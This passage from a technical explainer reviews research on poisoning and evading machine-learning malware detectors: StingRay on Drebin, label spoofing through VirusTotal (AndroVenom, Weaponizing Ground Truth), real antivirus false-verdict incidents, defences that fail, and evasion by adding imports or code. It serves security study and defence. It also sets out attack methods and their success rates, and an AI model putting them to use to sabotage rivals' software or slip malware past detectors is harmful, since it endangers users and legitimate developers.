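Hiding features protected the detector far better than hiding the algorithm. The example with 40 features helps to explain why. An attacker who can see only eight of the target's features can poison only those eight. Even if the poisoning lowered each of their weights by 0.2, the total would fall only from 2 to 0.4, and the detector would still flag the app. The surrogate doesn't use the other 32 features, so it may well classify the app as harmless. An attacker with a poor surrogate therefore cannot tell that the attack is likely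 to fail.

Reading the competitor's app is therefore not enough for the rival if the detector also uses information from elsewhere. Suciu and colleagues recommend drawing features from unrelated sources, so that an attacker who can manipulate one source has little influence over the others.

Two other simulated attacks support this advice. One targeted a system that uses Twitter posts and public vulnerability databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. The attacker could post tweets but not edit the databases, and only 6% of the attacks succeeded. The other targeted a system that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, partly from blacklists of misbehaving computers. An attacker with wide influence over the blacklist features succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 5% for one with limited influence.

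### Whether the poison keeps its label

The Drebin simulations assumed that every poison sample would receive the label "benign". To check this, Suciu and colleagues built real apps and submitted them to VirusTotal. They took the source code of benign apps and added ten entries from a target's manifest to each. They planned 25,482 apps for 549 targets, but technical problems meant they could build only 19,632.

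In 7,785 cases, VirusTotal labeled the base app malicious even though it came from Drebin's benign set, probably because antivirus companies had updated their products since 2012. In the other 11,847 cases, the base app was still labeled benign, and 10,536 of the modified versions (89%) kept that label.

An attacker could avoid outdated base apps by checking them first. If the attacker had relied on the old labels, only about 54% of the 19,632 submissions would have received the label the attack needed. The rest would have hurt the attack by teaching the detector to associate the target's features with malware.

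The 89% also applies only to apps with changes to their manifests. In the simulations, attackers who could change only the manifest succeeded at most 32% of the time. Reaching the 50% success rate also required changing features from the code, and Suciu and colleagues did not test how antivirus engines would label apps with those changes.

### Defences that look for harmful samples

RONI, the defence from the spam filter experiments, did not repair any of the attacks on Drebin. StingRay gets around it by design, because the attacker discards any sample that does noticeable harm. However, the test covered only 97 successful attacks, because RONI often ran out of time on Drebin.

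Suciu and colleagues also designed a target-aware version of RONI, which measures only the effect on the target. The defender must already know which item the detector got wrong and its correct label. The defence draws small random subsets of the training data and keeps those that produce a classifier that labels the target correctly. It then adds one suspect training item to each subset, retrains, and rejects the item if the share of classifiers that now get the target wrong is above a threshold. The process repeats with lower thresholds, since subtler poison is easier to detect once the most harmful items have been removed.

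This version repaired only 15% of the attacks on Drebin. It tests training samples one at a time, while StingRay relies on many samples that each have a small effect. A lower threshold catches more poison but also rejects more genuine apps, and an attacker can respond by adding more samples that are each weaker.

A third defence, called micromodels, trains separate classifiers on data from different periods and uses their votes to identify suspicious training items. It relies on a short attack corrupting only a few of the periods. It repaired 55% of the attacks on the breach predictor, whose data form a time series, but on Drebin it rejected the entire training set.

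### Evasion under the same limits

To test whether missing knowledge weakens evasion as much, Suciu and colleagues ran JSMA, an existing evasion attack, against a neural network that reads handwritten digits. JSMA calculates which pairs of pixels would do most to push the network towards a chosen wrong digit, and changes those first. The researchers also ran StingRay against a network that classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

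For photographs, StingRay starts with an image from the wanted class, such as a cat, and slightly changes its pixels until the network's internal representation of it resembles its representation of the target, such as a dog. The image still looks like a cat to a person. The table shows how often each attack would succeed if the attacker launched every attempt, including those that had failed on the surrogate.

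| Attacker's position | Evasion (digits) | StingRay (photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge and control | 80% | 74% |
| Some pixels unknown | 3%, 7% | 67%, 74% |
| Surrogate with a different design | 10%, 20% | 68%, 72% |
| Only 70% of the training images | 18% | 76% |
| Partly different training images | 18%, 19% | 74%, 68% |
| Only some pixels modifiable | 4%, 34%, 80% | 72%, 76%, 79% |

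The evasion success rate fell to between 3% and 20% in most of the weaker settings, even though nearly every attempt often appeared successful when tested on the surrogate. An earlier paper reported success above 80% for the same kind of attack with limited knowledge. Suciu and colleagues attributed the difference to how the earlier attacker generated training data, which produced a surrogate much closer to the victim's model.

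The two attacks were tested on different networks and different images, so the table does not show that poisoning is generally more reliable than evasion. StingRay also had an easier goal on the photographs, because the label the attacker wanted was always the one the model ranked second.

The photograph results depend on another generous assumption. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) object that StingRay's poison has to fill between 12.5% and 100% of every minibatch, the small group of images that a network processes before each adjustment to its weights. They think this may be unrealistic. Suciu and Tudor Dumitraș, who worked on StingRay, also co-wrote this paper.

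In the StingRay experiment, the victim had already trained its network and was updating it in batches of 32 images. Suciu and colleagues tried 4, 16 and 32 poison images per batch and kept the number that worked best. Successful attacks used only 16 poison images on average, but the images arrived close together. If the victim shuffled 16 poison images into a training set of 50,000, only about one batch in 98 would contain any poison.

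Suciu and colleagues point out that an attacker would need to control only some of the batches. But a rival who uploads files and waits for someone to collect them cannot control how the victim groups those files. This objection does not affect the Drebin results, because the researchers mixed the poison into the whole training set in those experiments.

### Blocking a harmless app instead

Suciu and colleagues say that false positives and false negatives are equivalent under their definitions, but they tested only false negatives on Drebin because they thought these would interest attackers more. A malware author usually controls the malicious file and could also try evasion. The experiments therefore do not cover attackers who need poisoning because they cannot change the target file, and the 50% success rate may not hold for them.

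The rival would have to start from malicious base apps, which make up only 4% of the Drebin collection, so there may be no close match for the competitor's app. The rival could create one by putting known malware into a copy of the app, much as the makers of FakeInstaller do with popular apps, but this would mean distributing working malware, which carries legal risks.

Getting the right label might be easier. Drebin labels a sample malicious if at least two of the ten scanners flag it, and benign otherwise. Adding the competitor's harmless features to malware does not remove the malicious code, so scanners that recognise the code should still flag it.

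The choice of features would matter more. So many benign apps request internet access that 77 malicious samples would hardly change the weight of that permission. As with unusual words in the spam filter, the rival would do better to copy strings that few other apps contain, such as the names of the app's components or the address of the competitor's server.

Drebin's weights suggest that this could work. For GoldDream, a malware family with only 69 samples in the collection, the second most important feature was the address of a single server, with a weight of 0.93. Arp and colleagues found that adding ten samples of a malware family to the training set raised the average detection rate for such families by more than 25%. But those families already had suspicious features, while the competitor's app starts on the benign side of the boundary.

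Poisoning would be harder still if the detector had already trained on the competitor's app, or on an earlier version with the same server address. The training set would then contain benign examples with the same rare strings as the poison. Suciu and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing targets from outside the training set. A newly released app would therefore be more vulnerable than an established one.

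A developer who wants fewer false alarms raises the score at which the detector flags an app, which makes it easier to get malware through and harder to get a benign app blocked. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on an unaltered copy of TikTok. Five poison samples were enough to make Drebin's linear classifier flag the app at a false positive rate of 1%, but 1,000 were not enough at 0.1%. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) also tests attacks in both directions, with 30 malicious and 30 benign targets.

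The features used in the poison would determine which other apps the detector blocks by mistake. Poison that uses the competitor's server address could also block the competitor's other apps, which the attacker might welcome. Poison that uses strings from a common advertising library could block thousands of unrelated apps, and the detector's maker would soon notice.

A blocked app is also more likely to be noticed than malware that gets through, because a developer whose app stops reaching customers will complain, while the malware's author has no reason to report the mistake. The complaint gives the detector's maker the target and its correct label, which target-aware RONI needs. Drebin can also show which features contributed most to a detection. If the main one is that the app contacts its own developer's server, an analyst has a good clue about which training samples to inspect.

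## Antivirus verdicts as a route into the training data

To get a competitor's app blocked, a rival needs poison samples that resemble the app and are labeled "malicious". StingRay's method would require starting from real malware, which is easy to get labeled malicious but hard to make resemble the app. The rival could instead start from a copy of the app and try to get the label source to mislabel it as malicious.

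Many malware detectors are trained on labels from VirusTotal, which is open to the public. VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) describes the original arrangement, in which anyone could submit a suspicious file and receive the results of several antivirus scanners, and the antivirus companies received new malware samples in return. According to *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, VirusTotal reports are the source of the labels in EMBER, a dataset of Windows programs used to train several well-known detectors. Anyone who can change the scanners' verdicts on a file may therefore be able to choose its label in somebody else's training set.

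Antivirus companies ran into this weakness years before researchers studied it as a form of poisoning.

### False verdicts that spread between companies

In 2009 a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked the security firm Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners on the site flagged the file. Kaspersky's *On the way to better testing* describes this test and the company's own larger version, which it presented to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, added fake detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over several days. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies were flagging those ten files.

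Kaspersky blamed the copying of verdicts on the way magazines compared antivirus products. Some tests used hundreds of thousands of files, too many to check by hand, so testers often treated a file as malware if several scanners flagged it. A company that correctly passed a harmless file could then lose marks because other scanners had flagged it, so copying a competitor's verdict was safer than disagreeing.

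The figure of 14 makes the demonstration look more clear-cut than it was. ESET, a competitor that had not flagged any of the files, pointed out in *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several companies flagged only one or two of them, and that one company called them merely "suspicious". Kaspersky conceded that some detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, rules that flag a file for looking unusual. Its account doesn't include how often the ten files without fake detections were flagged, which would have shown how many false alarms the heuristics produced on their own.

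Kaspersky made the same mistake. In March 2010, Panda Security found that Kaspersky's scanner had started to flag Panda's harmless test file as a known backdoor program, a few days after Panda's own scanner had flagged it.

Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia, ran a similar test in about 2012, which its chief executive, Boris Sharov, described to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files, said that they were clean, and asked how the laboratory's scanners classified them. Seven products flagged them immediately, and a week later half of the products did. Dr.Web had planted no false verdicts of its own, so the first errors must have come from other companies' scanners.

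These tests showed companies copying verdicts, which does not necessarily poison a learned model. Traditional antivirus engines rely heavily on signatures, patterns that identify known malware. A company that copies a false verdict may only add that file to its list, without changing its verdicts on other files. Targeted poisoning requires the system to generalise from the poison to a target that the attacker has not modified.

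ESET's response contains one hint that the fake detections generalised beyond Kaspersky's files. It cites a report that at least two products also flagged a trivial new program, apparently because it shared a compiler and settings with those files. ESET suggested that a company might have written a rule for that compiler in response to the fake detections, but did not establish this.

### False alarms on unaltered programs

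In August 2015 Reuters published much more serious allegations. Two anonymous former employees said that Kaspersky had secretly sabotaged rivals on and off for more than ten years, with a peak between 2009 and 2013. They said staff put bad code into copies of common programs and sent the copies anonymously to VirusTotal, so that rivals would flag the copies and, if the resemblance was close enough, the genuine programs as well. The former employees named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets but would not describe any attack in detail.

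Kaspersky (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" in a statement and said that its only experiment of this kind was the public one in 2010. Sharov told KrebsOnSecurity that he was not sure Kaspersky would have deliberately attacked another company, and he questioned the timing of the anonymous claims. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the best-documented attack, which hit Microsoft in 2013.

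Kaspersky's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, said that the company had itself been a victim. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Kaspersky (2015) says that its laboratory received dozens of doctored files through VirusTotal and similar channels over several months in 2012. They were copies of the Steam games client, the QQ messaging client and a games program from Mail.ru, with malicious code added. The company's automated system classified the copies as malicious and stored them in its database. When the developers released updates in November 2012, the system flagged them because they closely matched the stored copies.

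This attack is much closer to targeted poisoning than the 2010 experiment was. The attacker added samples to the data behind the detector, which caused the detector to misjudge programs that the attacker had not altered. The attacker did not need to see new versions of a program in advance, because the system matched files by similarity and a new version usually resembles the old one. The main doubt is whether the system had learned anything in the statistical sense or only looked up the nearest entry in its database.

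Jia and Batchelder (2013) use the word "poisoned" in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, Microsoft's account of its own incident. On 6 March 2013, the company's automated systems took in hundreds of clean files that someone had altered to look like malware to antivirus scanners. The next day, the systems issued false detections for a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility. Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours, but they had already affected hundreds of thousands of customers.

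*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, a conference presentation by the same two employees (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), shows how widely such files can spread. Many companies shared the roughly 300 altered files with one another and wrote signatures for them, and one of Microsoft's partners produced a false alarm after copying a signature. About 2,000 junk files with a similar purpose followed from late April. Two altered files reached the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that grades antivirus products, because testers relied on the companies that supplied their samples.

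Batchelder and Jia assumed that these attackers were probing for weaknesses and expected a false alarm against one chosen victim's program to come later. Their search of the previous three months found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. According to Kaspersky, the companies that met in 2013 to discuss the attacks considered a rival antivirus firm and a malware author as possible culprits.

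The industry tightened its procedures. Microsoft began to detect altered clean files automatically and wanted companies to attest where the samples they shared came from. AVG told Reuters that waves of bad samples had arrived about four times a year for four years, and that they stopped after the company introduced special filters. VirusTotal (2015) invited large software developers to submit their catalogues, so that it could mark the files as trusted and tell antivirus companies when they flagged one by mistake. In 2016, VirusTotal announced rules that required companies to contribute a scanner in order to receive the other scanners' results. Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses* reported a claim by the security company Trend Micro that some smaller firms had been using VirusTotal's data in place of their own malware patterns.

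These measures help antivirus companies avoid one another's mistakes, but they are less help to someone who trains a separate detector on files and verdicts downloaded from VirusTotal. A catalogue of trusted files, for instance, contains the competitor's genuine app but not the altered copies that the rival uses as poison.

### Label spoofing

Lan and colleagues, whose simulated attack on TikTok came up earlier, call this approach label spoofing. The attacker takes a harmless app and adds a fragment that antivirus engines recognise from known malware but that does nothing in the app. The engines correctly detect the fragment, but the app remains harmless. Anyone who uses their verdicts as labels will record the app as malware.

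The attack works because antivirus engines and learned detectors look at different things. An engine may react to a single small pattern anywhere in a file. A learned detector typically computes features from the whole file, or only from certain parts of it, and a small addition may barely change them. If g(x) is the label that the label source gives to file x, and φ(x) is the set of features that the detector computes from it, the rival needs an altered copy t′ of the target t such that

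g(t′) = "malicious" and φ(t′) ≈ φ(t)

In the example of the detector with a single suspicion score, a spoofed file would still score about 4, like the competitor's app, but would now get the label the rival wants.

Label spoofing is clean-label to the extent that the attacker cannot write labels and each sample's label matches the antivirus engines' verdicts. But an analyst who ran the app would find no malicious behaviour and would reject the label. Lan and colleagues treat label spoofing as separate from both clean-label poisoning and attacks that change labels directly, because the attacker obtains the wrong label by exploiting how the engines work.

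They define the victim as a developer who trains a detector, separate from the antivirus companies' main engines, on files and verdicts collected from VirusTotal. They do not assume that the companies retrain those engines on VirusTotal files.

### What AndroVenom showed on VirusTotal

Lan and colleagues named their method AndroVenom and tested the labelling step on the real VirusTotal. They started with 20,769 benign apps from 50 Google Play categories and managed to unpack and rebuild 20,284 of them. They then made a spoofed version of each.

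To avoid contaminating a public source, the researchers uploaded only 160 of the spoofed apps to VirusTotal, chosen at random, and marked each one as synthetic malware made for research. Antivirus engines flagged all 160, with an average of 13 of the 62 engines flagging each app. A tool that combines the engines' labels into a single malware family consistently named the family the added fragment came from, so an attacker can also choose what kind of malware the app appears to be. VirusTotal later deleted the samples at the researchers' request.

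As a control, they rebuilt all 20,284 apps without adding anything and uploaded them. No engine flagged any of them, so the engines were not reacting to signs of tampering in general.

Whether 13 detections are enough depends on the threshold the dataset's developer sets. Drebin's developers required detections from two of ten scanners, and *Weaponizing Ground Truth* describes a threshold of about ten engines as common. Most of the spoofed apps would meet either threshold. The standard deviation across apps was only two detections, so a developer who required 20 would probably have accepted very few of them as malware.

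In a second experiment, the researchers avoided VirusTotal and installed spoofed apps on emulated phones with no internet connection, each running a commercial antivirus product. Nine of the 14 products worked offline, and at least one of the nine flagged every one of the 19,067 apps that could be installed.

### Five mislabelled variants of TikTok

Lan and colleagues only simulated the next step, in which the mislabelled apps mislead a detector. They used about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, training on 80% and testing on the rest. The target was TikTok. For detectors that use Drebin's features, they made each poison sample by adding a different extra feature to TikTok's features, and they labelled all the poison samples "malicious". They repeated each attack on ten random splits of the data, so a success rate of 80% means eight successes out of ten.

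Five variants make up 0.015% of the training set. The table shows how often they got the unaltered TikTok app flagged, and what happened when the researchers set the detector to allow fewer false alarms. The last two columns show how much malware each detector caught before any poisoning.

| Detector | Success at 1% false positives, 5 variants | Success at 0.1%, 5 variants | Success at 0.1%, 100 variants | Malware caught at 1% | Malware caught at 0.1% |
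|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin features, linear | 100% | 0% | 0% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| Drebin features, boosted trees | 100% | 0% | 80% | 96.6% | 88.2% |
| Drebin features, neural network | 80% | 60% | 30% | 90.4% | 51.9% |
| Patterns of function calls (MaMaDroid) | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85.4% | 58.9% |
| Graph of function calls (MalScan) | 100% | 80% | 100% | 88.6% | 66.8% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the attack nearly always worked. At 0.1%, the results depended on the detector. The linear classifier, an SVM, resisted even 1,000 variants, probably because moving a training sample further from the boundary doesn't reduce an SVM's loss once the sample is far enough on the correct side. Extra copies of the poison therefore stop raising TikTok's score, which may remain below the high threshold needed for a 0.1% false positive rate.

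Boosted trees, which combine thousands of small decision trees, can more easily make an exception for one small region. The attack's success rate on this model rose with the number of variants and reached 100% at 500. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model learned the exception partly because of its flexibility, which also made it their most accurate detector with Drebin's features.

A developer cannot easily avoid the attack by choosing the stricter setting, because the linear classifier that resisted it caught only 57% of malware at that setting, compared with 92.5% at the looser one.

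The poison did little visible damage elsewhere, changing the detectors' malware detection rate by only a percentage point or two at the 1% setting. That rate is a coarse measure of damage, since it would hardly change if the poison also caused false alarms on a few apps that resemble TikTok. An indiscriminate attack needs far more poison. Lan and colleagues spoofed 328 assorted benign apps, or 1% of the training set, and the linear classifier's false positive rate rose only from 1.7% to 2.2% with malware detection held at 95%.

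The TikTok result covers only one target, so it does not show how often a rival would succeed against an ordinary app. The researchers also made the variants in feature space, editing the lists of numbers that the detector takes as input instead of building altered copies of TikTok and having antivirus engines label them. The 160 uploads showed that engines mislabel spoofed apps, and the simulation showed that mislabelled variants can cause a detector to make errors, but no single experiment tested the whole attack, from an altered app to a false alarm on the original.

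A real training set might also contain genuine versions of an app as popular as TikTok, and these would work against the poison. Lan and colleagues note that antivirus companies could protect some legitimate apps with lists of trusted developers' signatures, which altered copies lack.

### Why filtering by nearest neighbours fails

Lan and colleagues tested Deep k-NN, a defence that looks for mislabelled training samples by comparing each sample's label with the labels of its k nearest neighbours in feature space. If an app labelled "malicious" is isolated among benign apps, its label looks like an error, and the defence filters the app out.

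TikTok's poison samples are nearly identical to one another, and they all have the same wrong label. With 100 variants in the training set, the nearest neighbours of each variant are mostly other variants, so their labels match its own.

The researchers tested the defence against 100 variants, with k set to 3 and to 11. At the 1% false positive setting, the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time against every detector, and its success rate against the neural network rose from 70% to 100%. At the 0.1% setting, the defence often stopped the attack but also severely damaged some detectors.

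| Detector at 0.1% false positives | Attack success: no defence / k = 3 / k = 11 | Malware caught: no defence / k = 3 / k = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin features, linear | 0% / 0% / 0% | 61.7% / 61.3% / 64.1% |
| Drebin features, boosted trees | 80% / 30% / 0% | 86.8% / 78.4% / 69.3% |
| Drebin features, neural network | 30% / 60% / 80% | 54.1% / 54.1% / 57.9% |
| Patterns of function calls (MaMaDroid) | 100% / 70% / 0% | 55.5% / 30.1% / 9.2% |
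| Graph of function calls (MalScan) | 100% / 0% / 0% | 62.6% / 15.2% / 12.7% |

A detector that catches 9% of malware is useless, however it classifies TikTok. Most of this loss comes from the defence rather than the poison. On clean training data, the defence with k = 11 cut MaMaDroid's detection from 58.9% to 12.1%, presumably because it discarded many correctly labelled apps whose neighbours belonged to the other class.

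Lan and colleagues did not test the defence against fewer than 100 variants, so their test may still understate how well it works against a smaller attack. If the training set contains only five variants, each has at most four others near it, so at k = 11 at least seven of its neighbours must be other apps. If most of those are benign, they outvote the poison. The rival would then need more than five variants, though even 100 are only about 0.3% of the training set.

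### Thirteen engines and sixty targets

AndroVenom requires the attacker to know of a part of the app that antivirus engines scan but common research detectors ignore, because it puts the added fragment there. Lan and colleagues recommend that developers compute features from that part too, which might let them notice the difference.

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Jieshuai Yang and colleagues removed this dependence. Their attacker knows nothing about the victim's detector and only submits files to antivirus engines and observes the verdicts. The attacker finds small changes that flip an engine's verdict, relying on the likelihood that they will matter little to any detector that considers the whole file. The attacker then makes many slightly different copies of each altered file, because one mislabelled sample may not be enough.

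They worked with a collection of 241,070 Windows programs, half of them malware. They could make harmless files look malicious to ten of 13 antivirus engines, with an average success rate of 86% on those ten. They found no usable change for the other three.

To imitate VirusTotal, they combined the 13 engines into one label source, which labelled a file benign only if all 13 engines did. This rule makes it hard for a malware author to get a benign label, but a rival who wants a harmless program labelled malicious needs only one engine to flag it.

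A test on the real VirusTotal removes that concern for the labelling step. The researchers altered 30 harmless programs, which raised the average number of engines flagging them from 0 to 25.9. That is well above the usual thresholds, so the method achieved what the rival wants. Altering 30 malware files reduced their average from 52.4 engines to 29.4, but a dataset builder would still label them as malicious, so the method did not achieve what the malware author wants.

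The researchers used the same 60 programs as targets for poisoning. They added between 5 and 100 mislabelled samples per target to the training data of eight detectors. Together, the detectors used six kinds of features, including raw bytes, sequences of instructions and images generated from the file. The researchers then tested the detectors on the unaltered targets. The table shows the average results with labels from the 13 engines.

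| Poison samples per target | Poisoning rate per target | Total poisoning rate | Harmless targets blocked | Malware targets passed | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.220% | 58.33% | 54.17% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.404% | 71.25% | 69.58% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.955% | 80.42% | 83.73% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.874% | 81.25% | 85.41% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.711% | 87.50% | 96.66% | 92.08% |

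The paper's main result is 92.08% success with 0.06% poison per target. But the researchers attacked all 60 targets at once, so the detectors had trained on 3.711% poison, about 60 times as much. A developer looking for contamination would have had roughly 6,000 bad samples to find instead of 100. Half the poison taught the detectors to flag certain harmless programs, and the other half taught them to pass certain malware. The poison for one target may therefore have helped or hindered the attack on another, so the average doesn't show exactly what a single attacker would achieve with 0.06%.

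Two smaller experiments come closer to the rival's position. One targeted only the WannaCry ransomware, and the other targeted only the main scanning program in Kaspersky's antivirus product. With 100 poison samples, all eight detectors misjudged each target. With five poison samples, half of the detectors misjudged WannaCry and three-quarters misjudged Kaspersky's program. The low figure per target is therefore realistic for at least these two files, but two files are weak evidence about programs in general.

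The poisoned detectors appeared to work normally. Their average F1 score on clean test files, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, was 97.37%, compared with 97.43% without poison. The test set contained about 48,000 files, so errors on 60 chosen programs would barely affect the score.

### Six defences and the duplicates they leave behind

Yang and colleagues applied six existing defences to the most heavily poisoned detectors. Five removed the 5% of training samples in each class that looked most suspicious. The sixth, deep partition aggregation, divided the training data into five parts, trained a model on each, and combined their predictions by vote.

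The most effective filter targeted samples with abnormal training error, but the attack still succeeded 82.14% of the time against it. With the other filters, the success rate was between 83.10% and 86.67%. Since poison made up less than 4% of the data, a filter that removed 5% of the data could in principle have removed nearly all the poison. The filters evidently removed mostly genuine files instead.

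Outlier detection fails because these poison samples are valid programs with ordinary features. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data fails because the poison is divided along with the clean data. If 100 variants are split among five models, each model gets about 20 of them and a fifth of the clean data, so the poisoning rate in each part stays roughly the same. Voting works best when the poison can reach only a minority of the models, which would require many more parts or far fewer variants.

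Some results were better than the averages. The error-based filter reduced the attack's success from 100% to 55% on one of the image-based detectors. No defence did comparably well across all eight detectors, and a few combinations made the attack more successful.

The variants' obvious weakness is that they are copies. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers look for groups of nearly identical files and limit how many enter the training set or how much weight they carry. They also recommend recording where each file came from. Lan and colleagues propose searching for files that have almost the same features but conflicting labels, as TikTok and its mislabelled copies do. Neither team tested these ideas. Such a search could also flag correctly labelled files, such as FakeInstaller's malicious copies of popular apps.

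Developers may also get better labels by rescanning files after some months, because, as ESET observed in 2010, a company may flag a file at first and withdraw the verdict after an analyst has examined it. But an analyst has to notice the file first, and the verdict may not change if the engine flagged the file for containing a fragment of known malware. Yang and colleagues list rescanning, duplicate filtering and manual review among the checks that their experiments left out but that real developers may already apply.

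## A malware author who controls the file

A malware author wants a detector to pass a harmful file, whereas the rival firm wants it to block somebody else's harmless app. The malware author controls the file, and so can rebuild it as often as necessary and release only a version that gets through. Evasion is therefore the obvious choice, because it works on the existing detector and needs no access to the training data.

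### Which changes leave the malware working

Most detectors compute a score before they assign a label. Demontis and colleagues describe evasion as a search for the version of the file with the lowest score:

minimise f(φ(t′)) over all t′ in Ω(t)

Here t is the original malware, φ turns a file into a list of features, f is the detector's score, and Ω(t) is the set of altered versions the attacker can produce. Against Drebin, the attacker succeeds once the score falls below zero.

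On Android, adding features is mostly safe. An app still works if it requests an extra permission or contains extra code that never runs. Removing features is riskier. If the author deletes a permission, the functions that depend on it stop working. The author can encrypt some text, such as network addresses, to hide it, but the app then needs code to decrypt it, and that code may add suspicious features. Android also checks apps as they run and closes those with certain errors, so a careless deletion can disable the malware.

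Suppose Drebin gives a piece of malware a score of 1, and a call for sending text messages adds 1.12 to that score. Deleting the call would lower the score to −0.12 and get the file past the detector, but malware that makes money by sending expensive texts would be useless without it. The author instead adds three features that are common in harmless apps, with weights of −0.6, −0.4 and −0.3. The score falls to −0.3, and the malware still works.

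This calculation assumes that the malware author can switch each feature on separately. The author can only change features by editing the program, and there may be no working program with exactly the desired features. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints on a realistic attack. The attacker must have a way to make the change automatically, the malware must still do its job, the file must look plausible to a human analyst, and the change must survive routine cleaning, such as the removal of unused code. For example, adding a permission that the app never uses doesn't break the malware, but it fails the last constraint if the defender ignores unused permissions.

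To meet these constraints, the attacker often has to add more than intended. A new function call needs valid inputs and supporting code, which bring their own features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write the result as

φ(t′) = φ(t) + δ + η

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effects. In the example, if the code for one of the three harmless features also needs a system call with a weight of 0.4, the score ends at 0.1 and Drebin still flags the file. Side effects can also happen to lower the score. *PAD* (2023), a paper on defending malware detectors, mentions preliminary experiments in which they did not notably weaken attacks on a refined set of Drebin's features, so they may matter less in practice than the example suggests.

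Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a working evasive file can exist only if some permitted change to the feature list would fool the detector. An attacker can therefore check the feature list first, and if no permitted change fools the detector, no evasive file can be built. The reverse does not always hold, because a change that fools the detector may not correspond to any working file. It does hold if the attacker can make every permitted change exactly, as with digital images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately.

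The same researchers built an attack that adds code from harmless apps to malware, and tested it on a collection of 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. The attack evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM, a version of Drebin that Demontis and colleagues had hardened by spreading the weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. Producing an evasive app took a few minutes on average, but the attacker knew everything about the detector, including its weights.

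### What the attacker can learn about the detector

An attack by someone with that much knowledge is called white-box. The attacker can calculate which changes would lower the score most, without trial and error. Few outsiders know a commercial detector this well, so researchers use white-box attacks mainly to estimate the worst case.

In a query-based attack, the attacker submits altered versions of the file to the detector and uses the output to choose the next change. Many real products return only a verdict. The attack is easier if the detector also returns a confidence score, because the attacker can then see whether a change helped even when the verdict stays the same.

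In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the file against a surrogate model and hopes that the real detector makes the same mistake. The attacker doesn't need to contact the real detector beforehand, but a poor surrogate can make the attack fail, as often happened in Suciu and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits. Transfer and queries also work well together, since the attacker can use the surrogate to find possible changes and a few queries to test them.

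### Twenty added imports

Windows programs include a list of the system functions they may call, known as imports. Detectors often use this list as evidence, and an attacker can add to it without changing the rest of the program. Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Benign*, tested how far such additions can disguise malware. They collected 3,799 Windows files, of which 678 were malware and the rest belonged to five categories of harmless software, such as office tools and security tools. Their detector combined four classifiers to sort each file into one of the six categories.

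For each malware file, the researchers picked the harmless category it already resembled most. They trained a neural network to choose imports that would move the file into that category. The network could only add imports, so it could not remove anything the malware needed. The attacker knew which features the detector used and had representative training data, but did not know the detector's weights.

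The table shows the share of malware that the detector still caught, averaged over 20 runs. Without any changes, it caught 87.5%.

| Imports added | Chosen by the network | Most common in the category | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

Adding random imports had almost no effect, so the choice of imports mattered much more than the number. With 20 imports, 99% of the files that got through were also classified in the intended category. The attack is therefore error-specific as well as aimed at particular files. Dautartas and colleagues suggest that a company might trust a file more if it looks like a security tool, but they have not tested this.

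The results varied considerably between runs. With 20 imports, the standard deviation was 18 percentage points, and each run tested only about 100 malware files.

The researchers also added 50 imports to each of ten real malware files and submitted the modified files to VirusTotal. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71. None of those engines was used to train the attack, so it transferred to some extent. But at least 12 engines still flagged each file. Many users would still have been protected, and anyone building a dataset with a threshold of ten engines would still have labelled all ten files malicious.

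VirusTotal results can also differ from those of the products customers install, which may watch what a program does when it runs. The study did not cover such behavioural detection or an attacker who can only submit files and read the verdicts.

### Learning a strategy that works on new files

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sees only the detector's verdicts. Its system, Replicant, uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. At each step, the system either adds a piece of code from a harmless app to the malware or submits the malware to the detector. It receives a large reward for evading detection and a small penalty for each addition and each failed submission. It trains on a surrogate and learns a policy, a general strategy for choosing the next step, which it can apply to malware it has never seen.

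The researchers used 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained seven types of detector, each on three sets of features and two different years of data, and tested all 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target. The surrogate and the target always had different training data. The attacker could submit each malware file to the target up to 20 times.

The table compares this approach with a simple transfer attack, in which Replicant prepares a file against the surrogate and uses it unchanged on the target.

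| How the surrogate differs from the target | Success with the policy | Average queries | Success with prepared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different apps from the same year | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Different year | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Different type of detector | 87.4% | 5.8 | 44.7% |
| Different features | 78.8% | 7.6 | 42.5% |
| All of these | 73.0% | 8.5 | 41.3% |
| Average of all pairings | 78.8% | 7.4 | 43.3% |

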